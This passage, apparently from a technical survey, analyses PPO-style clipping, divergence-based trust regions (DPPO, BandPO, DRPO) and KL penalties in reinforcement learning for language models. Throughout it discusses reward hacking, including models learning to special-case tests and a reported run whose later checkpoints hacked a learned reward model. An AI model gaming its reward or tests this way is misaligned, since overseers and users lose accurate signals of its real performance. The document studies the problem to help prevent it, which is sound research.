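J is the expected reward, ξ is now the largest absolute reward, and D̄ is the total variation at each token, added up over a response and averaged over responses from μ. If the surrogate gain is larger than either subtracted term, the expected reward rises. The trust region is the set of policies close enough to μ for that term to stay small.

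Neither inequality includes M0. μ changes with each batch, and the trust region moves with it. The guarantee also covers only the reward that the trainer computes, so an update can satisfy it by making either hacks or correct answers more common.

At realistic settings, the two formulas are too loose to guarantee an improvement. With responses of 1,000 tokens, a maximum reward of 1 and a total variation of 0.1 at every token, they subtract about 20,000 and 400 from the predicted gain, although the reward can't fall by more than 1. The first formula subtracts less than 0.1 only if the total variation stays under 0.00022 at every token. The averaged form subtracts much less when the change is concentrated in a few tokens. If one token in each response shifts by 0.01 and the rest don't change, it subtracts 0.04, while the other form subtracts 200. The theory gives a reason to stay near the behaviour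 policy, but it doesn't justify any particular clip bound.

### The four cases of the clipped objective

TRPO enforced its limit as a constraint, which requires second-order information about the objective and scales badly. In 2017, PPO replaced the constraint with clipping. For each token, the trainer multiplies the advantage by the ratio and by the clipped ratio, then takes the smaller product. The table shows this calculation for ε = 0.2, using the advantages from the earlier group of four responses, one correct and three wrong.

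| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller term | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.73 | 1.5 | 2.60 | 2.08 | 2.08, clipped | none |
| +1.73 | 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.04, unclipped | raises the token's probability |
| −0.58 | 1.5 | −0.87 | −0.70 | −0.87, unclipped | lowers the token's probability |
| −0.58 | 0.6 | −0.35 | −0.46 | −0.46, clipped | none |

Inside the interval, the clipped and unclipped terms are equal, so clipping has no effect. Outside it, the clipped term is constant and its gradient is zero. The objective uses that constant term only when the token's ratio has already moved past the bound in the direction its advantage favours. In the middle two rows, the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, so the full gradient still pushes it back.

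The objective must take the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots with the clipped term alone, and training failed on every task. Without the unclipped term, movements (the equivalent of tokens) whose ratios were on the wrong side of the interval lost their gradient too.

When a trainer makes only one update per batch, as in the reasoning stage of *GLM-5*, every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. How far that update moves the policy depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and any cap on the gradient's size. *DAPO* uses 16 updates per batch, so the clip can take effect from the second update.

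The trainer computes ratios before each update and doesn't check them again afterward. In their largest runs, Qi and colleagues split each batch of 256 prompts into eight mini-batches, one per update. If the trainer goes through the batch once, each response is used in only one update. The ratio of a token in the eighth mini-batch therefore reflects the seven earlier updates but not the update that uses that token.

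Mismatches between the sampling and training software move ratios away from 1 before any update. When Qi and colleagues measured this effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the ratios varied widely for low-probability tokens even though the differences in probability were small, so some of what the clip removes is numerical noise.

### What bounded ratios would guarantee

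If the ratio of every token in the vocabulary stayed between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the clip would limit both of the usual distances from the behaviour policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu} |r(a) - 1| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi} \log r(a) \le \log(1 + \varepsilon)$$

With ε = 0.2, total variation is at most 0.1 and KL divergence at most 0.18 nats per token. The KL limit can be tightened to 0.020 nats because ratios average 1 under the behaviour policy, so some tokens must lose probability when others gain it. The worst case puts half of the behaviour policy's probability on tokens with a ratio of 1.2 and half on tokens with a ratio of 0.8.

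Over a response of 1,000 tokens, that bound still allows 20 nats. The worst-case ceiling for a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and an initial reward of 0.5 was 5 nats for the whole run. A clip that worked perfectly could therefore permit four times as much movement in a single batch, though real updates move most tokens far less than the bound allows.

The argument fails because its premise, that every ratio stays inside the interval, need not hold. In each context, clipping applies only to the ratio of the sampled token, one of perhaps 100,000 in the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues prove that the sampled action's ratio can stay within bounds while the KL divergence is infinite. In the three-token example, the behaviour policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.66, 0.22 and 0.12. Suppose the sampled token is A, and the update leaves A at 0.66 but moves all of B's probability to C. A's ratio is 1,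 so the clip has no effect. Total variation is 0.22, more than twice the supposed limit. The KL divergence of the current policy from the behaviour policy is 0.35 nats. In the opposite direction, which Wang and colleagues use, it is infinite because B's probability has fallen to zero.

A language model can't push a token's probability to exactly zero, so the infinity matters little in practice. But a bound on one token's ratio still places almost no constraint on the other tokens in the same context.

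### Why sampled tokens escape the interval too

Clipping doesn't reliably keep even the ratios that the trainer measures within bounds. A clipped token has no gradient of its own, but its probability depends on parameters that it shares with every other token in the batch. If the ratio for "Wait" has passed its upper bound in one response, the update may still raise it because "Wait" was useful in a similar context elsewhere. Nothing in the objective pulls the ratio back. As Lian points out, the clipped objective is flat beyond the bound, so it doesn't favour a policy just outside the interval over one far outside it.

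According to Wang and colleagues, if the step is small enough, a clipped ratio moves further outside the clipping range whenever the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that increases that ratio (or decreases it, if the advantage is negative). Momentum, which makes an optimiser continue in the direction of earlier updates, can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues checked about a million samples from simulated control tasks and found that the gradient condition held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task.

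In their experiments, the largest ratio exceeded 4 on nearly every task despite an upper clipping bound of 1.2. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of ratios were outside the clipping interval at the end of an iteration. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results on a simulated four-legged robot. At ε = 0.1, the best-performing setting, ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48, even though the learning rate fell steadily during training. More passes over the same batch widened the range.

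Sun and colleagues also prove that when every ratio lies between M₁ and M₂, total variation is at most the smaller of M₂ − 1 and 1/M₁ − 1. Total variation never exceeds 1, so this bound is informative only if M₁ is above 0.5 or M₂ is below 2, and the measured range meets neither condition.

Their remedy replaces the clip with early stopping. After each pass over the batch, the trainer averages |r − 1| over the samples and moves on to new data once the average passes 0.25, which corresponds to a total variation of about 0.125. This method did better than clipped PPO on four of the harder robot tasks. Adding a stopping rule based on KL divergence to ordinary PPO also helped on several tasks and limited the ratios. Unlike the clip, both rules measure how far the policy has moved after the updates.

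The clip slows movement away from the behaviour policy but does not limit how far the policy can move. When Wang and colleagues widened ε to 0.6 or removed the clip, ratios and KL divergences grew much larger and training failed on all their tasks.

The same excesses will not necessarily occur in language models, because the robot experiments used a learning rate of 0.0003, while language-model runs often use about 0.000001. But the theorem on shared gradients applies to any neural network, and a language model has far more unsampled alternatives at each step than a robot with a few joints.

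### A ratio is a poor measure of movement

For language models, the more serious defect is that the same ratio can correspond to very different changes in probability, which Qi and colleagues illustrate by comparing a rare token with a dominant one.

| | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Probability moved | Inside 0.8 to 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | no |
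| Dominant token | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | yes |

The clip would stop the rare token's probability at 0.00012, up from 0.0001, but would let the dominant token's probability in that context fall by almost 0.2.

The 0.19 in the second row exceeds the earlier limit of 0.1 on total variation because of the other tokens. Their combined probability rose from 0.01 to 0.20, so their ratios average 20. The clip would apply to those ratios if the tokens were sampled, but the behaviour policy samples any of them only about once in a hundred draws.

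Rare tokens come up often enough that clipping them affects training. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had a probability of 0.01 or less. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base without the clip for tokens whose behaviour probability was under 0.1, and the reward rose substantially faster. Removing both bounds worked best. Removing only the lower bound gave quick early progress, then a decline as entropy collapsed, and removing only the upper one gave little gain in speed.

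They also argue that clipping interferes with reasoning because the tokens that a GRPO run clipped most often include numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since". This is weaker evidence than the training runs. The list also contains "the", commas and brackets, and it ranks tokens by how many times the trainer clipped them, so a token can appear just because it is common.

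### DPPO: masking by probability moved

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), the method that Qi and colleagues propose, keeps the logic of the four cases and replaces the ratio test with a test of how much probability has moved. For each sampled token, the trainer does the following:

1. It takes the token's probability under the behaviour policy, μ, as the sampling software recorded it, and computes the probability under the current policy, π.
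2. It checks the direction. The update moves away from the behaviour policy if the advantage is positive and the ratio is already above 1, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio is already below 1.
3. It estimates the divergence between the two policies in that context. The simplest version treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else, and the total variation is then |π − μ|.
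4. If the update moves away and the divergence exceeds a threshold δ, the trainer discards that token's gradient. Otherwise the token contributes its ratio times its advantage as usual.

With δ = 0.15, the dominant token's fall of 0.19 exceeds the threshold and the rare token's rise of 0.0099 does not, the opposite of the result under ratio clipping. But Qi and colleagues set δ to 0.2 for most of their large runs, and that value would also allow the fall from 0.99 to 0.80. A version based on KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.05 nats, would still reject that fall because the divergence from μ to π is 0.18 nats.

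The two-outcome estimate can understate the true divergence but never overstate it. In the example where A stays at 0.66 and B's probability moves to C, the estimate is zero, and the ratio of A also shows no change. A fuller version tracks the 20 most probable tokens separately and would detect the change. In the one setting where Qi and colleagues compared the two, the fuller version brought no significant gain, which suggests that the changes missed by the two-outcome estimate rarely decided the outcome there.

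Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should reach nearly 100% on them. They set a very small learning rate and used each batch for four updates. DPPO came close to a perfect score. Training without any mask collapsed, as did CISPO, the loss that Mehta and Chen used to train adapters. In Qi and colleagues' own adapter run, CISPO fluctuated but did not collapse suddenly, as it had in one of the full-model runs.

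In a further experiment, Qi and colleagues started from the version with no mask and blocked only updates that lowered the probability of a token in a low-scoring response after that probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, although such updates never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. Training collapsed again when the threshold was raised to 0.8. Most of the instability seems to come from large falls in the probability of tokens that the model was confident about, and a ratio test allows especially large falls for these tokens. For example, a token with probability 0.99 can lose 0.19 before it reaches the ratio's lower bound of 0.8.

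Training stability also depends on whether the old policy's probabilities come from the sampler or the trainer. Many trainers recompute them with the training software and clip against the recomputed values. When Qi and colleagues switched DPPO to recomputed probabilities, the gap between sampler and trainer grew and training collapsed. Measuring against the probabilities the sampler recorded avoids this, and skipping the recomputation reduces training compute by about a quarter.

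In five larger configurations, four of them based on 30-billion-parameter models, DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores on competition mathematics than GRPO with a wider upper clipping bound. GRPO collapsed in one of the five.

DPPO's repair weakens protection against reward hacking, an effect these benchmarks don't measure. With δ = 0.15, a token with probability 0.0001 can rise to about 0.15 before the mask acts, a ratio of about 1,500. This helps when the token begins a correct line of reasoning, but it also lets a token that begins a hack grow faster than it would under ratio clipping, which is biased against rare tokens.

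### Bounds that depend on the token

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, achieve a similar effect by keeping the clip and changing its bounds. They show why no fixed bound suits all tokens. At ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.08 by only 0.016. Allowing it to rise by 0.4 would require ε = 5, which would nominally allow a token at 0.8 to rise by 4.0, though it can rise by at most 0.2 before reaching 1.

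BandPO starts from a divergence limit δ around the behaviour policy and asks how high or low a given token's ratio could go without any policy breaking the limit. The extreme case rescales all the other tokens by a common factor, which reduces a problem over the whole vocabulary to an equation in one unknown. If p is the token's behaviour probability, the bounds for total variation are

$$1 - \frac{\delta}{p} \quad \text{and} \quad 1 + \frac{\delta}{p}$$

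with zero as the floor and 1/p as the ceiling. This is the same condition as |π − μ| ≤ δ, so for total variation BandPO and the two-outcome version of DPPO draw the same boundary. For KL divergence there is no such formula, and the trainer finds the bounds numerically. At the limit of 0.05 nats that Li and colleagues recommend, a token at 0.08 can rise to about 0.19 and a token at 0.8 to about 0.90. An ordinary clip of 0.2 would stop them at 0.096 and 0.96.

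Li and colleagues tested BandPO on four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points higher than with the symmetric clip, and 0.8 to 3.1 points higher than with a wider upper bound. In the 3-billion-parameter run, rare tokens hitting their upper bound accounted for about 20% of all clipping under the fixed bounds, and up to 60% early in the run with the symmetric clip. BandPO reduced this share to nearly zero but clipped about as many tokens in total as the symmetric clip, so it shifted the restriction from rare tokens to common ones.

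BandPO's divergence limit determines where it clips, but clipping only stops a token's gradient at that bound. Updates from other tokens can still carry the policy past the bound, as in PPO.

### Repairs that pull the policy back

Truly PPO, the method in Wang and colleagues' paper, adds to clipping a gradient that pulls the policy back when it has moved too far. In the simpler form, called rollback, the objective slopes downwards beyond the clip bound, so the gradient reverses for a token whose ratio has passed the bound. The full version replaces the ratio test with a test of the KL divergence from the old policy, taken over all actions in the current state. While this divergence is below δ, the objective is the ordinary surrogate. Once it exceeds δ and the sampled action has moved in the direction the surrogate favours, the objective subtracts α times the divergence.

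On a simulated walking robot, Truly PPO reached the target score in 54% of the steps PPO needed, and its average reward late in training was about 25% higher. On a hopping robot, the figures were 62% and 15%. On most of the tasks, it also beat a version of PPO that applied a KL penalty at every distance and adjusted the coefficient automatically. That result is not evidence against a KL penalty to M0, because the penalty in those runs measured distance from the previous policy.

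Yao and colleagues apply the same idea to DPPO. Several of them also worked on the original method, and their criticism is that it discards the gradient beyond the boundary and so gives no correction. Their replacement, Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), multiplies each token's gradient by a weight that varies smoothly. For an update that moves away from the behaviour policy, the weight is

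$$w = 1 - \frac{|\pi - \mu|}{\delta}$$

If δ were 0.2, a token that had moved by 0.1 would keep half its normal gradient, one that had moved by 0.2 would have none, and one that had moved by 0.3 would have half its normal gradient in the opposite direction. For updates that bring the token back, the minus sign becomes a plus, so the gradient grows.

Yao and colleagues compared the methods in six settings, including some with low-precision arithmetic, which widens the gap between sampler and trainer. DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six. GRPO often collapsed at low precision. DPPO with the new weight applied only outside the boundary did about as well as full DRPO, so most of the benefit seems to come from the correction outside the boundary. The paper gives the threshold δ as 12.5, but this is presumably the strength of the penalty, since no probability can move by more than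 1 and a δ of 12.5 would keep every weight between 0.92 and 1.08.

The same experiments suggest that a trust region is not always necessary. Training with no limit performed strongly in some settings, and hard limits sometimes made results worse. But without a limit, accuracy fell during training in three of the six settings, most sharply from 0.25 to 0.17 on a 4-billion-parameter model.

DRPO's pull is also proportional to the size of the advantage, and removing this factor made training unstable. As a result, the pull disappears on prompts where every response gets the same reward, while a KL penalty to M0 still applies. Such prompts become common as the model learns to pass the verifier every time.

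### Which policy the distance is measured from

| Method | What it limits | Distance from | Beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO clip | sampled token's ratio | behaviour policy | gradient is zero |
| Early stopping | average of \|r − 1\| over the batch | behaviour policy | trainer moves on to new data |
| Truly PPO | KL over all actions in a situation | behaviour policy | penalty pulls back |
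| DPPO | estimated divergence in each context | behaviour policy, as the sampler recorded it | gradient is zero |
| BandPO | sampled token's ratio, with bounds that depend on its probability | behaviour policy | gradient is zero |
| DRPO | change in the sampled token's probability | behaviour policy | gradient reverses |

Truly PPO and DRPO pull the policy back toward a model that is at most a few updates old. If that model has already begun reward hacking, the pull preserves the hack. BandPO's formula includes a KL term to the reference model alongside its new bounds, so it treats distance from the reference model separately from distance from the recent model.

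A better trust region did little to prevent reward hacking in one of Qi and colleagues' experiments. They trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model against a learned reward model, once with GRPO and once with DPPO, which was designed to control each update more accurately than the clip. After 150 steps the reward was 36.7 with GRPO and 51.3 with DPPO. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against those of a rival system, the DPPO model's length-adjusted win rate was 80.9%, up from 59.4% before training. By step 450 DPPO had raised the reward to 70.3, but later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, and they reported the model from step 150. AlpacaEval is itself a proxy. The experiment also had no matching run with a KL penalty to M0, so it can't show how much an anchor would have helped.

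## How far clipped updates carry the model over a whole run

The clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 is measured relative to the behaviour policy, which changes with every batch, so it limits each batch's update but not the total change over a run. However, there is a serious argument that real runs move the model much less than clipping allows.

### Permitted ratios multiply

Suppose the starting model, M0, gives a token a probability of 0.01 in some context, and each batch multiplies that probability by 1.2, the upper clip bound. After 25 batches, the probability has grown by a factor of about 95. The table treats all other tokens as a single alternative.

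| After batch | Token's probability | KL from the previous policy (nats) | KL from M0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.0004 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.009 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.105 | 4.2 |

The token's own ratio never leaves the interval. The ratios of the alternatives fall below 0.8 in the last three batches, but the clip applies to them only if the behaviour policy samples them. Even a clip that kept the ratio of every token in the vocabulary inside the interval would only delay the rise to 0.95 until batch 32.

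Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from M0 can't exceed the sum of the distances moved in each batch. If the ratios are fully bounded, each batch adds at most 0.1. After ten batches the bound reaches 1, the largest possible total variation distance, and no longer rules anything out. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the divergence from M0 can exceed the sum of the divergences between successive policies. The 25 divergences add up to 0.25 nats, and the divergence from M0 is 17 times that sum.

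Log ratios add across batches, so a perfect clip would limit the growth of any token's log-probability to 0.18 per batch. Over 100 batches, that allows the token's probability to grow by a factor of about 83 million. At the optimum of a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the probability of one response relative to another can grow by a factor of at most 22,000, however long the run lasts. A single token's probability can grow by more than that after 55 batches at the clip bound.

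The clip permits this path, but a run won't necessarily follow it. A token with probability 0.01 appears in one response in a hundred, and its probability rises only if the responses containing it tend to beat their group's average. Many updates also cancel out. A hundred steps of 0.18 in random directions typically leave the log-probability about 1.8 from where it began, compared with 18 if all the steps go the same way. Unlike sampling noise, a flaw in the verifier stays the same from batch to batch, so a reward hack is among the behaviors most likely to be reinforced consistently.

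### From one position to a whole response

Suppose ten positions in a 1,000-token response change as much as the token above did, and the other 990 don't change. The response's KL from M0 is then 42 nats, but the average per token is only 0.042. The per-token average can therefore be small even when the model has changed completely at a few decisive positions. Total variation also accumulates, so a shift of only 0.001 at each of 1,000 tokens can add up to a shift of 1 for the whole response.

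The Jensen–Shannon divergence is less sensitive than KL to how rare a token was before training. It averages each model's KL from the midpoint of the two models' distributions and can't exceed 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses it to compare Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by DAPO and GRPO. The token that rose from 0.01 to 0.95 would score 0.57. A token that rose to 0.95 from one in a million would score 0.60, although its KL would be 13 nats instead of 4.2. The bounded measure therefore mostly discards how rare the token used to be, which is the most useful information for detecting the growth of a rare hack.

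### What training runs record

Reports on penalty-free runs usually show drift as a curve rather than a final figure. Lambert shows a GRPO run that trained OLMo-2-7B directly from its base model with β = 0 for about a million episodes. The reward climbs, while the logged KL from the reference rises and then fluctuates. Lambert considers this shape healthy, and it is evidence against the worst case, in which the distance keeps growing with every batch. But the policy can change a great deal while staying equally far from M0, so a level KL curve doesn't show that it has stopped moving.

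The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives the clearest comparison of training with and without a KL penalty. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.001, keeping the original model as the reference. It then continued from the resulting checkpoint twice, once with the same β and once with β = 0. The team measured and penalised KL with the non-negative estimator common in GRPO. When training continued with the penalty, the KL fell rapidly toward zero, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition improved little once the policy was close to the reference again. The team therefore set β to zero for its released models.

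In this run, the penalty reversed drift that had already accumulated, which a clip cannot do. The penalty's pull toward the reference must have caused the reversal, because the worst-case ceiling on KL divergence at β = 0.001 is hundreds of nats, too loose to have forced it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the report on NVIDIA's prolonged-training recipe, also found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss, which is why that recipe resets its reference.

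*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning models, gives a different reason for dropping the penalty: the policy diverged substantially anyway, so keeping the reference model wasn't worth the compute. Both accounts can be right, since how strongly the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference depends on the coefficient, the strength of the reward signal at that stage, and how the trainer implements the penalty.

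The effect of a KL penalty depends on how it is implemented. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares the gradients of different KL terms. The correct gradient pushes down a sampled response's log-probability with a weight of ln(π/ρ), where π is the current policy's probability and ρ the reference model's. GRPO differentiates its non-negative KL estimate directly, which gives a weight of 1 − ρ/π. This weight never exceeds 1, however rare the response was at first. If a response's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.95, the correct weight is 4.6 and GRPO's is 0.99.

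The gradient of GRPO's KL penalty, averaged over the current policy's samples, is that of forward KL, which averages the log ratio over the reference model's responses. The penalty formula uses reverse KL, which averages it over the current policy's responses. If a hack rises from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5 while all other responses shrink in proportion, the reverse KL is 2.8 nats and the forward KL is only 0.7. Many comparisons of GRPO with and without "the KL penalty" therefore test a term that does less to stop rare responses from growing than the formula suggests.

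Removing the penalty has also destabilised some runs. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it, and that a penalty coefficient of β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that without an anchor, forward KL for Qwen3-4B oscillated sharply and training collapsed around step 120, though the method was self-distillation rather than ordinary reinforcement learning.

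### The argument that drift limits itself

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty (β = 0). For comparison, they trained it on the same prompts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses answers written in advance. They ran dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and scores on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding. As the GRPO models improved on a new task, their benchmark scores hardly changed. The SFT models' benchmark scores fell substantially as they improved, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

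The team then looked for a measure that predicts how much a model forgets. Language-model runs take too much compute for a large search, so they built a small task in which a network is given a handwritten digit and can answer with any digit of the same parity. They measured forgetting as the accuracy the network lost at classifying pictures of clothing, and fitted it as a quadratic function of each candidate measure.

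| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 96% |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Best measure of weight change | 58% |

For the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. On the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to the original network's predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the distribution the model learns matters more than the algorithm.

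They trace the smaller drift to the source of the training data. On the chemistry task, GRPO and a simpler method that learns only from correct responses trained on samples from the current policy and stayed close to the starting model. SFT and a method that contrasts correct with incorrect answers used outside data and moved further away. Learning from incorrect answers therefore made little difference to the drift.

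Their theoretical explanation starts from rejection sampling. Discarding the responses that the verifier rejects, and keeping the rest in their original proportions, gives the closest policy in reverse KL among all those that always pass:

$$\pi^\dagger(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{J_0} \ \text{ for accepted } y, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\dagger \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\ln J_0$$

Here π₀ is M0's distribution and J₀ is the probability that M0 passes. On this account, policy gradient repeatedly fits the model to its own accepted responses. If the family of possible policies has a suitable shape and each fit is nearly exact, the process converges to the closest policy in that family that always passes. If the family is unrestricted, this policy is π†, which the optimum under the KL penalty also approaches as β shrinks to zero.

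Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally have the required shape. The requirement of nearly exact fits matters too. An ordinary gradient step moves only a little toward the fit, and such steps widen the lead of whichever accepted response is already more likely, as in Moya and colleagues' three-response example. Suppose that in the same setup M0 answers correctly with probability 0.2, hacks with probability 0.3 and writes a rejected response with probability 0.5. The passing policy closest to M0 keeps hacks at 60% of accepted responses, but under exact gradient ascent hacks make up about 83% of them by the time the verifier accepts 99% of responses. The KL from M0 is then 0.76 nats, while the minimum for that acceptance rate is 0.64. A policy can therefore have a KL close to the minimum and still hack much more often than the policy that attains the minimum.

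### How much drift the reward requires

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) splits KL into a part that changes the reward and a part that only redistributes probability among outcomes with equal reward. For a verifier that accepts or rejects, the split is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = d(J, J_0) + J\, D_{\text{accepted}} + (1-J)\, D_{\text{rejected}}$$

where J is the current acceptance rate, d is the KL between the two acceptance rates, and the other two terms measure changes within the accepted and rejected responses. At the optimum of the penalised objective those two terms vanish. With β = 0 the objective gives the model no reason to keep them small.

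If M0 passes half the time on a prompt, d can't exceed 0.69 nats however good the model becomes. A measured KL of 50 nats would then include more than 49 nats of changes that the verifier doesn't distinguish, such as length, style, language or the balance between honest answers and hacks. Some of these changes may be necessary, because a network may have no practical way to reweight its successful responses exactly and may have to learn a new way of reasoning that succeeds more often.

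The few published figures suggest that drift is sometimes near the minimum needed for the reward gain and sometimes far above it. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured forward KL for small models after two epochs of GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.05. It was between 0.4 and 4.1 on instruction following and general knowledge. On Countdown, an arithmetic game, it was 34.9 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 70.6 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. These figures are presumably totals per response. An accuracy gain from 5% to 65% would require only 0.8 nats of forward KL, so even with a penalty the Countdown runs moved much further than the reward required.

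### Later tests of distance and forgetting

Chen and colleagues also found that models forget less when trained with reinforcement learning than with SFT. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown, GRPO raised accuracy by 60 percentage points and slightly raised the average score on other tasks, which included two safety benchmarks. SFT raised Countdown accuracy by 25 points and lowered that average by 36.

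KL predicted forgetting less reliably in their experiments, as the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct show. Each cell gives the forward KL, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

| Training method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0.05 | 2.6; 1.6 | 4.1; 0.3 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| SFT on the model's own initial answers | 52.4; 6.9 | 39.3; 34.6 | 796.7; 25.3 |
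| SFT on a larger model's answers | 61.1; 26.2 | 48.4; 28.9 | 1,254.7; 24.2 |

GRPO on Countdown moved the model further than either form of SFT on general knowledge did, yet it caused no forgetting. Across all the measured runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Pooling tasks with very different response lengths weakens any relation that holds within each task, so this result doesn't refute Shenfeld and colleagues. It does mean that a developer can't carry a safe KL threshold over from one task to another.

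Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). The trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. They conclude that sampling from the current policy explains most of the protection against forgetting. In a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, however, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new skill was far from anything the model already did. Base models that have to learn long reasoning may be closer to that case than instruction-tuned models learning to answer multiple-choice questions.

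Sampling from the current policy does not by itself keep the model close to M0. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyses a self-distillation method in which the model writes its own responses but learns token by token from a teacher that sees extra context. The paper proves that such a teacher generally pulls the model further from M0 than is necessary to reach the same success rate. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), another study of distillation, finds that the learning rate predicts forgetting better than the source of the responses does. A low learning rate may therefore explain some of the stability that researchers credit to on-policy data. It can't explain the whole difference from SFT, because when Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for SFT, the models forgot less but no longer reached the same accuracy on the new task.

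*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves limits on how far old skills drift when the objective's target explicitly includes those skills. Training on a verifier's reward with no KL penalty (β = 0) has no such target, so the proof does not cover it.

The experiments behind *RL's Razor* and its main reply also provide little evidence about long runs with heavily reused batches. Chen and colleagues updated the model immediately after sampling, so the clip never took effect, and their batch sizes imply roughly 190 to 310 updates per run. Shenfeld and colleagues trained for one epoch with at most two passes over each batch, and they say they didn't study the reuse of older samples. By comparison, the Skywork team's baseline ran for 2,700 steps.

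### When the nearest passing answer is a hack

The tasks in both studies reward answers that researchers can check against a known result, and neither measured reward hacking. The preference for nearby solutions should help on prompts that M0 usually answers honestly.

On a hard prompt, the same preference can favour the hack. Suppose M0 hacks with probability 0.001 and answers correctly with probability 0.00001. The closest policy that always passes the tests hacks 99% of the time and is 6.9 nats from M0. The closest policy that always answers correctly is 11.5 nats away. Minimising KL favours the passing responses that M0 was already more likely to produce, and for a difficult programming task those may well be special cases written to satisfy the tests.

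A model that learns to exploit one type of test may keep all its general knowledge and still follow instructions elsewhere, so reward hacking could spread without changing scores on the benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used to measure forgetting.

### What changes where the reward is silent

Longer training may explain why some teams find that a KL penalty preserves skills. In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images and text, with and without the penalty. Without it, the model improved faster at first on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, but its score later began to fall while the penalized model's score kept rising. The penalized model also did better on general benchmarks throughout and varied less during training. Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to lost knowledge. The result comes from one small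 model, but only the penalty differed between the runs, so it is more informative than a comparison between complete training recipes.

Their remedy weakens the KL penalty on correct responses, and weakens it more when more of the group's responses were wrong. For a correct response, they multiply β by 1 − e^{e(d−1)}, where d is the share of responses in the group that were wrong. If half were wrong, the penalty keeps 74% of its strength, and if nine in ten were wrong, it keeps 24%. The resulting model improved from 57.8 to 66.2 on the reasoning benchmark MathVista and from 54.1 to 61.3 on the general benchmark MMStar. Training also included a separate change that discourages long wrong answers, so these gains can't be attributed to the adjusted penalty alone.

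How much a KL penalty limits accuracy gains varies. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), GRPO raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on mathematics from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and to 54.0% without it. That 0.6-point difference would hardly justify giving up any protection the penalty provides, but the test covered only mathematics, so it couldn't show whether the penalty preserved other skills.

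A verifier's score also doesn't measure variety among correct solutions. Theorem-proving systems depend on this variety because they make many attempts at each problem and need only one to succeed. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports that standard GRPO reduced success over many attempts. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.1, with no other change, stopped the decline but brought no substantial improvement over the base model.

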